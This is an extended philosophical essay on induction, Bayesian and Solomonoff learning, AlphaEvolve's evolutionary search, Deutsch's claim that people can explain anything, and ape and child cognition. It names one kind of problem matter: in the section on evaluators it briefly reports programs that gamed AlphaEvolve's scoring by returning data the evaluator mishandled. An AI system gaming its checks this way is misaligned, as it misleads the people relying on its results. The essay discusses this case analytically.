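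Popper agreed with Hume that no such reasoning exists, and denied that science needs it. The claim that all swans are white doesn't follow from seeing a million white swans, but seeing one black swan refutes it. He therefore held that theories come first, as guesses, and that observations can only eliminate them. David Miller, in *Machine Guessing*, doubts that generalising from experience is a definite procedure. Suppose an animal shakes a branch and a fruit falls. It might conclude that shaking this tree brings down fruit, that shaking any tree does, or that shaking anything in the morning does. The event fits all three, so before generalising the animal has to decide what type of event to treat it as, and the event itself doesn't settle that.

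The gap is wider for explanations, because they usually describe things nobody has observed. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) uses a standard result about causes to make this point against machine learning. Suppose a data set contains only barometer readings and storms. Falling needles might cause storms, storms might make needles fall, or low air pressure might cause both. All three can produce exactly the same data, and a model that predicts storms from the readings would do equally well in each case. But only in the first would pushing the needle down by hand cause a storm.

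The result holds for any learner who only watches, including a human. A learner who can push the needle will soon find that no storm follows. Text also contains reports of many such experiments, and a machine that runs programs or controls laboratory equipment can do its own. Most machine learning researchers would still accept the general point. They say that every learner needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others, because data alone never single out one pattern. The first premise is therefore largely accepted, and the dispute is over where a learner can get what the data don't supply.

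### Bayesian updating

The best-known answer to Hume replaces certainty with probability. Thomas Bayes's theorem, from the eighteenth century, gives the probability of a hypothesis *h* after someone learns the evidence *e*:

*p*(*h*|*e*) = *p*(*e*|*h*) × *p*(*h*) ÷ *p*(*e*).

If a theory *h* implies the evidence *e*, then *p*(*e*|*h*) is 1, and learning *e* divides the old probability of *h* by *p*(*e*). Unless the evidence was already certain, *p*(*e*) is less than 1, so the probability of *h* goes up. Successful predictions would then support a theory, as most people think they do.

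Popper objected that observations supporting a theory support its rivals just as much. Martin and colleagues adapt one of his examples, in which all the observers live in Raleigh. One hypothesis is that all swans are white, and another is that swans are white in Raleigh and black everywhere else. If the hypotheses start with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.02, and the evidence had a probability of 0.5, they rise to 0.2 and 0.04. The ratio is still five to one, and would remain so after a million swans in Raleigh. Popper called this "shattering". A Bayesian can answer that no method could use Raleigh's swans to decide between theories that agree about them, and that looking at swans in another city would settle the matter at once. Popper also used Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, with the evidence available in 1917, but that is a poor example because Mercury's orbit already favoured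 Einstein's theory.

The swan example does show that a preference for the simpler theory has to come from somewhere other than the evidence. Bayesians put this preference into the prior, the probability they assign to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. Deutsch would say the Raleigh theory is a bad explanation because nothing accounts for the exception.

Deutsch's main objection concerns where hypotheses come from. His 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* describes someone watching another person cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling. To imitate this in new circumstances, the observer has to guess what each action is for. Bayesian updating can adjust the probabilities of guesses the observer already has, but it can't add "he is making a fire" to the list. This is correct, because Bayes' theorem gives probabilities only for hypotheses that have already been supplied.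 But it shows only that a learner needs a way to produce hypotheses as well as a way to judge them.

Deutsch also denies that scientists are looking for probable theories. In his conversation with Carroll, he pointed out that an ellipse is one kind of epicyclic path (a path made by circles moving on circles), so the theory that planets move on epicycles can't be less probable than the theory that they move on ellipses. But Galileo preferred circles, which are less probable still, because they left less to explain. Deutsch also thinks Einstein's theory of gravity is probably false, but saying so explains nothing. Carroll asked how physicists could decide which theories of dark matter to test without giving them probabilities. Deutsch answered that they should judge which experiment is most likely to increase knowledge. That sounds rather like another probability, though he insisted that nobody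 can calculate it.

Popper measured the content of a theory by how much it rules out, and a theory that rules out more is less likely to be true. This is a good reason not to choose theories by their probability alone, but it is a weak objection to the training of language models, which doesn't reward cautious statements. A model can give the next word a high probability only by giving all the other words a low one, so the penalty for poor predictions favours models that rule a lot out.

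### The Popper–Miller theorem

In 1983 Popper and Miller published a short proof in *Nature* that was meant to show that probability provides no inductive support at all, even when evidence makes a hypothesis more probable. They rewrote the hypothesis as two statements joined by "and":

*h* = (*h* or *e*) and (*h* or not-*e*).

The evidence *e* logically implies one part of *h*, "*h* or *e*", so any support it gives that part is deductive. The other part, "*h* or not-*e*", is the weakest statement that, together with *e*, implies *h*. Popper and Miller took this second part to be what *h* says beyond the evidence.

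The statement "*h* or not-*e*" is false only when *e* is true and *h* is false, so its probability beforehand is 1 − *p*(*e*)(1 − *p*(*h*|*e*)). Once we know *e*, it can be true only if *h* is, so its probability becomes *p*(*h*|*e*). The change is therefore

*p*(*h*|*e*) − 1 + *p*(*e*)(1 − *p*(*h*|*e*)) = −(1 − *p*(*h*|*e*))(1 − *p*(*e*)).

Neither bracket can be negative, so the probability of this part never rises.

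For example, someone draws a ball at random from ten numbered 1 to 10. Let *h* be "the number is 1 or 2" and *e* be "the number is 5 or less". Then *p*(*h*) is 0.2, *p*(*e*) is 0.5, and *h* implies *e*. Learning *e* leaves five possible balls, so *p*(*h*|*e*) is 0.4, and the formula gives −0.6 × 0.5 = −0.3.

| Statement | True for | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h* | 1, 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
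| *h* or *e* | 1 to 5 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| *h* or not-*e* | 1, 2, 6 to 10 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

Popper and Miller concluded that all probabilistic support is deductive, and that evidence always lowers the probability of the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond it. They called the result "completely devastating" to the inductive interpretation of probability.

Critics accept the algebra but reject the way of splitting *h*. As Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* explains, most of what follows from *h* follows only from the two parts together. In the ball example, "the number is 1, 2 or 3" follows from *h*. It doesn't follow from *e*, which leaves 4 and 5 open, so it goes beyond the evidence. It doesn't follow from "*h* or not-*e*" either. Yet learning *e* doubles its probability, from 0.3 to 0.6. The table also shows why learning *e* lowers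 the probability of "*h* or not-*e*". That statement was true of balls 6 to 10 only because *e* was false of them, and the evidence rules those balls out.

Popper and Miller conceded in 1987 that there are such examples. They replied that the statements in question always share some content with the evidence, and challenged their critics to find a better definition of what goes beyond the evidence. A statement that shares no content with *e* can't gain support from *e*, but this is a much weaker claim than their original one. Intellectual Mathematics cites a 1994 paper by Howson and Franklin, according to which nearly everyone had rejected the split.

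Deutsch has revived the theorem with Matjaž Leonardis, and told Carroll in 2023 that they had been writing a paper on it for years. In his version, evidence that supports a theory often counts against the theory's consequences, and supports only those that restate the evidence or nearly restate it. He illustrated this with Linda, a character from a well-known psychology experiment. Seeing Linda go to work at a bank makes it more probable that she is both a banker and a feminist. That implies that she is a feminist, but her job is no evidence of this and may be evidence against it.

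Carroll replied that her job also makes it more probable that she is a banker and not a feminist, so he saw no reason to become more confident that she is a feminist. Deutsch said that the credence that she is a feminist and the credence that she isn't had both risen, which is impossible because the two must add up to 1. The example does show that evidence can support a theory without supporting everything the theory implies. Bayesians can accept this because they calculate the probability of each consequence separately.

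The claim about restating the evidence is harder to accept. Suppose half the coins in a bag have two heads and the rest are fair. If a coin drawn at random is tossed and lands heads, the probability that it has two heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the probability that its next toss will also be heads rises from 0.75 to about 0.83. The second toss is a different event from the first, and a learner who predicts it better has learned something useful. Thomas concludes more modestly from the theorem that raising a hypothesis's probability doesn't supply its explanatory content. That is true, but it repeats Deutsch's point about the fire and doesn't depend on the disputed split.

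### Searching every computable hypothesis

Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s, starts with every computable hypothesis, so it doesn't have to invent any. It assigns a weight to every program that could have produced the data, halving the weight for each additional bit of length, as the Legg–Hutter formula does. When new data arrive, it removes the programs that predicted them incorrectly and uses the weights of the remaining programs to predict what comes next.

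Suppose the data are 0101010101 and only two programs remain. A 10-bit program prints 01 forever, and a 16-bit program prints 01 five times and then only 1s. The shorter program has 2⁶ = 64 times the weight of the longer one, so the method gives a probability of 64/65, or about 98%, that the next digit is 0. If the digit is 1, the method discards the shorter program and uses the longer one. Nobody has to think of the longer program at that point, because it was on the list from the beginning, so on this view invention is a kind of search.

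*misc raw responses to a tract of Critical Rationalism*, a forum post about one of Deutsch's talks, complains that Deutsch doesn't realise how many of his objections Solomonoff induction answers. It answers the objection that updating can't add a hypothesis to the list, at least for hypotheses that a program can express. It also answers Popper's objection that a universal law has a probability of zero before any evidence. *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (2020) explains that no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. One of Popper's reasons was that a law covers infinitely many cases. If each swan independently had a 99% chance of being white, the probability that a thousand swans were all white would be about 0.004%, and it would approach zero as the number of swans grew. Solomonoff induction doesn't treat the cases as independent.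 It gives a small but nonzero weight to a short program that outputs "white" for every swan.

However, no computer can carry out Solomonoff's method. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ programs of 300 bits, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and no general procedure can tell which programs will ever produce an answer. Any real search can try only a tiny fraction of them, and choosing that fraction well requires knowledge that the method doesn't supply. It is misleading to say that Solomonoff has explained invention, because his method assumes that every explanation has already been invented.

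Still, Deutsch writes that a person's quest for understanding is a search problem "in the broadest sense", in a space of ideas far too large to search exhaustively. But he denies that the search has a predetermined objective. Solomonoff's search has one, because it always favours short programs that fit the data.

The shortest program might still only describe the data, as a yearly wave describes temperatures. But suppose the data also included the length of the day, the height of the Sun and the seasons on Mars. Adding a separate formula for each would make the program longer, while a program that represented tilted, orbiting planets could use the same few numbers for all of them. With sufficiently varied data, the second program would plausibly be shorter. Nobody has proved that this happens in general, and the barometer example shows that it can fail when the learner can't intervene. If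 it does happen, a fixed preference for short programs would sometimes select an explanation, whether or not anything in the process understood it.

### Fitting and guessing

*Words as Difference Makers* (2026) classifies language modelling as clearly inductive. It interprets a trained model as a huge collection of probabilistic laws, each linking a piece of text to what comes next. Training changes these laws slightly in response to new data, whereas in Popper's account scientists discard a theory once observations refute it.

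Popper's followers can't simply agree, because if induction doesn't exist, machines can't be doing it, and their success must have some other source. Donald Gillies thought that successful learning programs counted against Popper's rejection of induction. In reply, Miller accepts that the programs' success has another source, and argues that inference beyond the evidence is either plain guesswork or the use of procedures that somebody has guessed will suit the task. But his reply makes the third premise less useful to critics of AI, because if machine learning is guesswork too, they have to show what is wrong with its guesses.

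Thomas tries to do this by arguing that the guesses come from a closed set. A network's design determines a family of possible models, one for each setting of the weights. Training can move the network from one model to another within the family but never enlarges the family, so it can't correct an error if doing so requires a different kind of model. To enlarge the family, engineers have to change the design, for instance by adding an external memory.

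But by this standard a universal computer is also closed, because its hardware never changes, and so is a brain with a fixed anatomy. The test should be whether the fixed part can build and use new representations. A language model that can write programs, run them and store the results has the kind of external memory that Thomas says would change the family. His argument applies better to a network that only predicts the next word than to one that uses such tools.

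Language learning is a problem for Deutsch's version of the argument. In the 2019 essay, he says that humans learn language by creative conjecture and criticism, and that nobody can imitate new, complex behaviour without understanding what its parts are for. He adds that no AI of the time could do this. Language models have since learned to follow instructions and write fluently about combinations of subjects that nobody had tried. Either their training involves something like conjecture, or there is another way to acquire language. Deutsch could choose the second answer, because a model needs far more text than a child hears. But he would then have to give up the claim that imitating new, complex behaviour always requires understanding.

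### Variation and selection

Evolution is the best-known case of knowledge arising without anyone understanding it. Genes vary at random, the variants that reproduce better become more common, and over many generations this has produced eyes and wings. Deutsch and Thomas both call the result knowledge, but not explanatory knowledge, so evolution doesn't refute the premise that explanations require conjecture and criticism.

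Evolution did, however, produce brains that create explanations. Deutsch discusses whether people could make an AGI by letting a population of ape-like AIs evolve in a simulated world. He objects that a successful experiment would be the most immoral in history, because of the suffering along the way, and that nobody knows how to prevent the resulting society from suppressing new ideas. But he doesn't say it couldn't work, so he allows that a process without understanding could create a mind that explains things.

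AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, repeatedly varies computer programs and selects among them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes its application to 67 mathematical problems. The paper introduces the method with a problem about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. The problem is to find the largest number of lines that can join 50 points without forming a triangle or a closed loop of four points.

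A person first writes a simple program that produces such a graph. They also write an evaluator, which gives the graph a higher score for more lines and subtracts points for triangles and four-point loops. They can add advice in ordinary language too. AlphaEvolve then picks some of the better programs and has a language model change them. It runs each new program, scores the result, and keeps the best ones to change in the next round. It also preserves some variety so that it doesn't get stuck with many copies of one idea. After thousands of requests to the language model, the surviving programs may look very different from the one the person wrote.

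The best graph for this problem, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has a short description as a program, while many mediocre graphs do not, so searching among programs is more likely to find it than changing a graph one line at a time. For harder problems, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that themselves search for a good graph or other object. Each program runs for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and its score is that of the best object it finds.

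This resembles conjecture and criticism more closely than the training of a language model does. The language model's weights stay the same throughout. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), which uses a similar system, points out that discovery happens without any training on the target problem. What is new in a surviving program therefore comes from changes that the language model proposed and the evaluator did not eliminate, rather than from fitting the model to data about that problem.

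Variety also matters, as it does in evolution. Georgiev and colleagues found that using only their strongest language model sometimes gave worse results than mixing in a cheaper one, perhaps because the cheaper model suggested different approaches. But on one of the harder problems, the cheaper model couldn't find the most elaborate constructions by itself, so the quality of the guesses mattered too. In Popper's account, as Miller summarises it, conjectures are blind and people use reason to select among them. AlphaEvolve differs in that its selection is mechanical and most of the intelligence is in the guessing.

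### Who writes the test

Deutsch's followers can reply that the machine did only the middle part of the work, because people chose the problem and wrote the evaluator. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which describes a related system, says that users have to hand-design an evaluator that programs can't cheat. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, programs sometimes got a high score by returning an unexpected type of data that the evaluator mishandled. Experts in the study spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead the system to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues, by contrast, needed a few hours at most for an average problem, so the amount of human work evidently depends on how easy the goal is to state.

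Whether a machine can learn an explanation from data also depends on what people have left out. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write programs that model how players behave in repeated games of rock-paper-scissors. This comes closer to science than counting lines in a graph, because a program might describe a process in the player's mind. But every program had to use the same inputs, which were the players' choices, the rewards and a memory of earlier rounds. AlphaEvolve could have found that players react to their opponent's recent moves, but not that slow players behave differently from fast ones, because nobody had supplied the response times. Deutsch's machine from 1900, which could never have come up with uranium, had the same kind of limit.

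A machine can deserve credit for solving a problem that people chose, just as a doctoral student does when the supervisor set the problem and can recognise a correct solution. The evaluator for the graph problem counts lines, triangles and loops, and contains no hint of the Hoffman–Singleton graph, so a machine can create something that was in neither its instructions nor its test.

Deutsch's better objection is that nobody can write the test for a fundamentally new explanation in advance. Suppose that astronomers in 1540 had used AlphaEvolve to improve their model of the planets, scoring each program by how well it predicted the planets' positions. Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun was at first about as accurate as the old one and still needed epicycles, so the evaluator would have given it little advantage. Its advantage was that it explained why the planets sometimes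 appear to go backwards. To value this, the astronomers would have had to recognize that their test left out something important, and a fixed evaluator can't change its own criteria. Georgiev and colleagues similarly report that AlphaEvolve works best when a problem has a smooth score that improves step by step, and sometimes struggles otherwise.

This objection would fail if a machine did the same with only the tests that people face, such as logical consistency and the results of experiments. It would have to notice that its score was rewarding the wrong thing, say why, and replace it. It would also have to introduce something that was not among its inputs, as Copernicus's successors introduced gravity, and the resulting explanation would have to solve problems that the original test didn't cover. Part of this condition is easier to meet in mathematics, because a proof checker applies the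 same rules of logic to every problem, so each problem doesn't need its own evaluator. In one case, Georgiev and colleagues passed a construction from AlphaEvolve to a second AI system, which proved it correct, and a third system wrote the proof in a form that a computer could check. But a proof checker determines only whether a conclusion follows, not which statements are worth proving or whether a proof explains why its conclusion is true.

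## The argument that people can explain anything explicable

Suppose a machine did notice that its test left something out, and invented an explanation to put this right. One would then want to know whether it could go on to explain things that no person could. Deutsch thinks it couldn't, because people can already explain anything that any mind can explain. According to Physics Today's review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, the theme of the book is that the faculty of seeking explanations is universal and can solve problems without limit. His argument starts from computers:

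1. A universal computer can simulate any physical process.
2. A brain with external memory, such as paper, is a universal computer.
3. Thinking is computation.
4. Therefore people can think whatever any mind can think, given enough time and memory.

In his 2019 essay, Deutsch writes that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", apart from limits of speed and memory that technology can remove. *The Beginning of Infinity* makes a stronger claim, that people can create every explanation that anyone could create, without a cleverer mind to supply it. This claim is about what people can find out with the program they have, whereas step 4 is about what a brain could do with the right program.

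### The Church–Turing–Deutsch principle

In 1936 Turing and the logician Alonzo Church conjectured that one kind of machine can compute every function that people would naturally regard as computable. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, found that standard too vague and instead counted a function as computable if some real physical system could compute it. The conjecture then becomes a principle of physics, that every physical system we could experiment on "can be perfectly simulated by a universal model computing machine" that operates by finite means. A simulation is perfect if nobody could tell the machine from the original by comparing their inputs and outputs. A machine operates by finite means if each step changes only a finite part of it, depends only on a finite part of it, and follows a rule that can be written out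 in full.

A Turing machine fails this strict version in a world that obeys Newton's physics. A ball in that world can be at any point along a line, and there are infinitely more such points than possible programs and inputs for a Turing machine, so the machine can only approximate the ball's motion. Deutsch described a quantum computer that, as far as anyone knew, could perfectly simulate every finite physical system. It computes the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine but does some tasks faster.

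Deutsch gives the principle the same standing as the conservation of energy. No experiment could refute it directly, because nobody could try the infinitely many programs that might simulate an apparent exception. But physicists would give it up if it contradicted a theory that had passed its tests. Deutsch saw no paradox in a device that computes what no Turing machine can, and he thought that even electronic calculators exist only because the laws of physics happen to permit them. Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that mathematicians' understanding is not computable and must depend on undiscovered physics. Few physicists or neuroscientists have accepted his argument.

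The argument about minds in the Oxford Martin School version of "Creative blocks" requires only that computers can imitate physical objects in arbitrarily fine detail. The imitation doesn't have to be perfect. Neurons are noisy, so a close enough imitation of a brain should think as well as the original.

The second premise is also fairly safe. A person with a pencil and plenty of paper can work through the steps of any program, so people are universal computers in the same sense that laptops are.

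Deutsch defended the third premise to Patel with the example of love. He argued that any special hardware for love, which an AGI or an unlucky person might lack, would affect the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that computed the right signals and chemicals could replace it. This argument assumes that a feeling is nothing more than the processing that goes with it, which Pinker doubts. The premise is easier to accept for explanations, since people can write them down and pass them on.

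### Running a program and creating one

Step 4 follows from the premises, but so does a similar conclusion about a washing machine's chip. With enough external memory the chip is a universal computer, so with the right program it too could think whatever any mind can think. The same goes for apes. Deutsch told Harris (2016), in *Surviving the Cosmos*, that a chimpanzee's brain could probably hold the knowledge of how to learn a language, and that surgery on a tiny scale could in principle put it there and make the animal a person. He gave Patel the same answer, and added that it would be highly immoral to do this because it would create a person inside deficient hardware.

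If a chimpanzee's brain could run a human mind, then people's ability to explain things must come from their program, not from having universal hardware. Deutsch accepted in Walker's dialogue that the difference lies in the program. The stronger claim, that the program people already have can create every explanation, therefore needs a separate argument. In the same dialogue, Deutsch said that no program could be more than an AGI, because no program can exceed the abilities of a universal Turing machine. This doesn't supply the argument, because the same limit applies to chess programs, and an AGI could do a great deal that they can't.

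A program could create explanations and still have a limited range. René Descartes held that bodies act on each other only by contact, and he explained the planets' orbits by a whirlpool of invisible matter. A mind whose program could propose only explanations of that kind could have universal hardware and produce new theories endlessly, but it would never come up with Newton's law of gravity, which describes a force across empty space.

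Defenders of Deutsch can answer that people don't have fixed limits of this sort. Leibniz and Huygens did reject Newton's force as absurd, but other people criticised the assumption about contact, and physicists learned to do without it. In the 2019 essay, Deutsch likewise requires an AGI to choose its own methods, standards and aims as well as its ideas, so that nobody could prove from its initial state what it will never think. This is a much better argument than the one from hardware, because it describes a feature of the program. But a program may have limits even if nobody can prove that it does. For example, many programs will never print a given number, although there is no general method for proving whether a program will.

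A second answer links creating explanations with understanding them. Someone with unlimited time could write out every possible text, shortest first, and read each one, eventually reaching every explanation that fits in a text. They would also have to understand the explanations and tell which are good, since a monkey typing at random would eventually produce the same texts without recognizing any of them. Anyone who can do this for every explanation can, in this very generous sense, create every explanation. There are about 10¹⁴³¹ texts of a thousand letters and spaces, so nobody will discover anything this way. But the stronger claim is about what is possible in principle, and it depends on whether there are explanations that people couldn't grasp even with the text in front of them.

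Deutsch holds that understanding and creating are the same ability. He thinks people learn from each other by conjecture and criticism, so a student who understands a theory has had to re-create it. Running a program doesn't require this. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules for manipulating symbols, without knowing what the symbols mean. A person who worked through an alien mind's program with pencil and paper would be in the same position. The alien's explanation would be somewhere on the paper, but the person might never learn what it was. So even step 4 is true only in a weak sense of "think" unless the person can also come to understand the result.

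### The appeal to the supernatural

Deutsch gives another argument for the stronger claim in chapter 3 of *The Beginning of Infinity*. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if the problem is speed or memory, computers can help, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If no automation could remedy the problem, then Rees's suggestion is "just another claim that the world is not explicable", which Deutsch regards as equivalent to an appeal to the supernatural. He says that if we are willing to believe in a realm that only superhumans can explain, we need never have given up the myth of Persephone.

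However, Rees supposes that other minds could explain what we can't, so his suggestion doesn't make anything inexplicable. The things we can't explain would still obey laws of nature. Chimpanzees don't understand quantum theory, but that doesn't make it supernatural. Deutsch could reply that chimpanzees explain nothing, so they can't be an example of a mind that explains some things and not others. But he would be assuming that no mind could fall between a chimpanzee's and one that can explain everything, which is part of what he is trying to establish.

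Deutsch's argument works better as advice. One can say "this is beyond us" about any unsolved problem, so it is a poor reason to give up on a particular one. Deutsch admitted to Patel that no experiment could refute his view that all interesting problems are soluble. He compared the claim that people can't solve a particular problem to the claim that a robot replaced Patel a minute ago, which Patel couldn't refute by experiment either. Before he takes a limit seriously, Deutsch wants an explanation of why it exists. Mathematicians have such an explanation for the propositions that nobody can prove or disprove. Even if the laws of physics contained a function *f* that nobody could compute, he said, physicists could still write down *f*(*x*) and study its properties.

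Harris offered an explanation of this kind. He argued that evolution never adapted our intuitions to the very small, the very large, the very fast or the very old, so our success with them is a happy accident that we have no reason to expect to continue indefinitely. Deutsch answered that all brains and computers have the same repertoire, apart from limits of speed and memory. This is again a point about hardware, not about the program that people have. Earlier in the conversation he had defended a broader claim, which he calls the momentous dichotomy, that either the laws of nature forbid a transformation of matter or someone with the right knowledge could bring it about. Harris tested this by imagining two surgeons stranded with a friend who has appendicitis, on an island where everything is as soft as cheese. Deutsch agreed that perhaps no knowledge on the island would be enough to save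 the friend, and counted this as a restriction that the laws of physics impose on people in particular places. But if being on the wrong island can limit what people achieve, having the wrong kind of mind might limit it too. The dichotomy leaves open whether people could create the knowledge they would need.

By his own standard, Deutsch also needs to explain why the human mind could explain everything in the universe. That ability would be remarkable if natural selection shaped the mind for survival in Africa.

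### Tallies, numerals and computers

Deutsch's explanation is the jump to universality. In chapter 6 of *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that people have often improved a system for some limited purpose and found that one more small change gave it unlimited reach. His main example is written numbers. The simplest method is the tally, with one stroke for each sheep or day. Roman numerals are shorter because they have separate signs for five, ten, fifty and so on, but above a few thousand a scribe had to invent more signs or tally in thousands by writing long rows of Ms. The website Erasmatazz describes the Greek system, which used different letters for the units, tens, hundreds and thousands and stopped at 9,000. In our alphabet, 5,481 would be fVQA.

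| System | 5,481 | One million |
|---|---|---|
| Tallies | 5,481 strokes | 1,000,000 strokes |
| Roman numerals | MMMMMCDLXXXI | 1,000 Ms |
| Greek letters | 4 letters | No numeral |
| Place value | 4 digits | 7 digits |

Place value can express any whole number with only ten signs, including zero, because a digit's position determines whether it counts units, tens, hundreds and so on. The same methods of adding and multiplying work for all these numbers. Greek mathematicians could extend their letter numerals, and Archimedes devised names for numbers larger than the number of grains of sand that would fill the universe, but his system still had a largest number. People didn't need such large numbers to count livestock, so place value's unlimited reach was a by-product.

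The example also raises a difficulty for Deutsch. Given enough time and memory, one can write any whole number with tallies, just as one can with place value. Place value is more compact, since doubling a number doubles the length of its tally but adds at most one digit to its decimal numeral. In practice, that compactness made advanced arithmetic possible. So two systems can both be universal while one is far more powerful, and someone who believes in superintelligence could say that it would surpass people in the same way that decimals surpass tallies.

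A system is also universal only over a particular range of things. Place-value numerals can represent every whole number, but people had to add fractions or a decimal point to write one third, and no finite string of decimal digits equals the square root of 2. Mathematicians can define the range exactly for numerals and computers. Nobody has a similarly exact definition of everything a mind could explain, so we can't check whether people can explain all of it.

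Computers provide a closer comparison with minds, and they have more than two levels of ability. A machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory can check whether a text contains an even number of brackets, but not whether every opening bracket has a matching closing one, because that may require counting without limit. With a stack, a pile from which it can take only the top item, the machine can match the brackets, but it still can't check whether a text consists of equal runs of three letters, like aaabbbccc. With a second stack, it can compute anything that any computer can.

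This supports Deutsch in that the last addition is small, its effect is unlimited, and no further stack would extend the machine's range. But it also shows that a system can solve infinitely many problems without being universal. Deutsch allows for something similar in *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he writes that there could conceivably be other levels between a thinking machine and a universal explainer. He only tentatively assumes that there are none, because people seem to have acquired their abilities in a single jump. On this comparison, apes might be explainers with one stack, and so might people, who have not yet come across a problem that shows it.

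### Cats, gorillas and children

If the ability to explain came in degrees, we would expect some animals to have a little of it. Patel raised this with Deutsch, using the example of a cat that wants to get through a door. The cat climbs onto a countertop and jumps onto the door handle, although it has never seen a cat or a person open a door that way. Patel thought the cat was conjecturing that pulling down the handle would open the door, then testing the conjecture. He concluded that the cat has at least a bounded form of creativity.

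Deutsch attributed the cat's success to its genes. A wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest has never seen that pattern of trees before, yet it avoids each one, because its genes contain a sophisticated program for turning what it sees into suitable behaviour. Another wolf in the same place would do the same. A cat's program for jumping onto branches might likewise work on door handles. By contrast, a dog stuck in a bush shakes itself, because it has no concept of temporarily making matters worse to get out. Deutsch said that telling a story was the same kind of activity as forming an explanation, and that animals could act out a story but not tell one.

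Experiments support only part of this. In 1898 the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when they pulled a loop or pressed a lever. The cats clawed at everything until they opened the box by accident. Over many trials they became faster, but usually without the sudden improvement that would suggest they had understood the mechanism. This counts against Patel's idea that the cat has a theory about handles. But the cats' genes didn't specify which loop to pull, so the cats gained new knowledge by trying things and dropping what failed. Deutsch's claim about dogs is also too strong. Wolfgang Köhler, who studied problem-solving in apes and other animals in the 1910s, described a dog that turned away from food behind a fence and ran round to reach it, though it failed when the food lay right against the fence. Storytelling is also an unfair test for animals without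 language, since Deutsch's 2019 essay accepts that explanations need not be verbal.

New Caledonian crows show how hard it is to judge such cases from behaviour alone. In 2002 Alex Weir and colleagues reported that a captive crow had bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food from a tube. When Sarah Beck and colleagues gave children a similar problem in 2011, few of those under five invented the hook, though most could make one after watching an adult. Judged only by the ability to invent tools, the crow would seem more likely than those children to be an explainer. But in 2016 Christian Rutz and colleagues found that wild-caught crows of the same species bend twigs in much the same way, so the hook may have owed as much to natural habit as to insight.

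Experiments can also test whether an animal looks for a hidden cause. In 2001, Daniel Povinelli and Sarah Dunphy-Lelii trained chimpanzees and young children to stand a block upright, and sometimes gave them one that looked right but always fell over. About 60% of the children looked at or felt the underside of the block. None of the seven chimpanzees did, though they kept trying to make it stand. Yet apes do make some inferences about things they can't see. Josep Call reported in 2004 that when he shook two cups and only one rattled, apes tended to choose that one, and they didn't treat an arbitrary noise as the same sort of clue. This is at least a limited grasp of how hidden food causes a sound, though Deutsch could call it another inborn program.

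He relies most on the psychologist Richard Byrne's research on gorillas. In *Aeon Magazine*'s longer version of "Creative blocks", he denies that apes have any hint of general intelligence, even those that recognise themselves in mirrors, and cites Byrne on how they learn from each other. Before eating stinging nettles, mountain gorillas in Rwanda strip the leaves from the stem, tear off the leaf stalks, and fold the leaves into a bundle that stings the mouth less. Byrne suggested in 2003 that a young gorilla could learn this method by noticing which movements regularly occur together and which results follow, without knowing what the others intend or why the method works.

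This helps Deutsch's case about apes but weakens the one about people. The 2019 essay cites Byrne's paper to support the view that copying without understanding works only for behaviour of very limited complexity. Byrne concluded nearly the opposite, that imitating complex and novel behaviour may not require any insight into other minds. Byrne's evidence isn't decisive, though. In 2008 Claudio Tennie and colleagues found that captive gorillas processed nettles in a similar way even though they hadn't grown up among gorillas that did so, so each may have worked out the technique individually.

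Direct comparisons of apes with children show where the largest early difference lies. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orang-utans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tests concerned space, quantity and cause, for example following a reward as it moved between cups. The social tests included learning from a demonstration and working out what someone was trying to do. These are the average shares of correct responses:

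| | Physical tests | Social tests |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orang-utans | 59% | 33% |

At this age children were no better than chimpanzees at dealing with objects, but about twice as good at dealing with people. Lewis Dean and colleagues found in 2012 that these social skills matter when knowledge has to build up. They gave groups of animals and children a puzzle box with three stages, which had to be solved in order and gave increasingly good rewards. After 30 hours with each group, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage. In five of eight groups of three- and four-year-olds, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children instructed each other, copied each other's actions and shared their rewards, and those who received more of this help got further.

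These comparisons favour the children somewhat, because their testers belonged to their own species, while the apes had grown up in captivity and faced human strangers. Still, the results fit Deutsch's theory that human thinking evolved for acquiring the knowledge of one's elders. They don't show that children copy by working out what each action is for. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed chimpanzees and children how to get a reward out of a box, and included some useless steps. When the box was transparent and those steps visibly did nothing, the chimpanzees left them out, but the children still copied them. One can say that the children guessed the adult had some reason for the steps, but the chimpanzees behaved more as if they understood the box.

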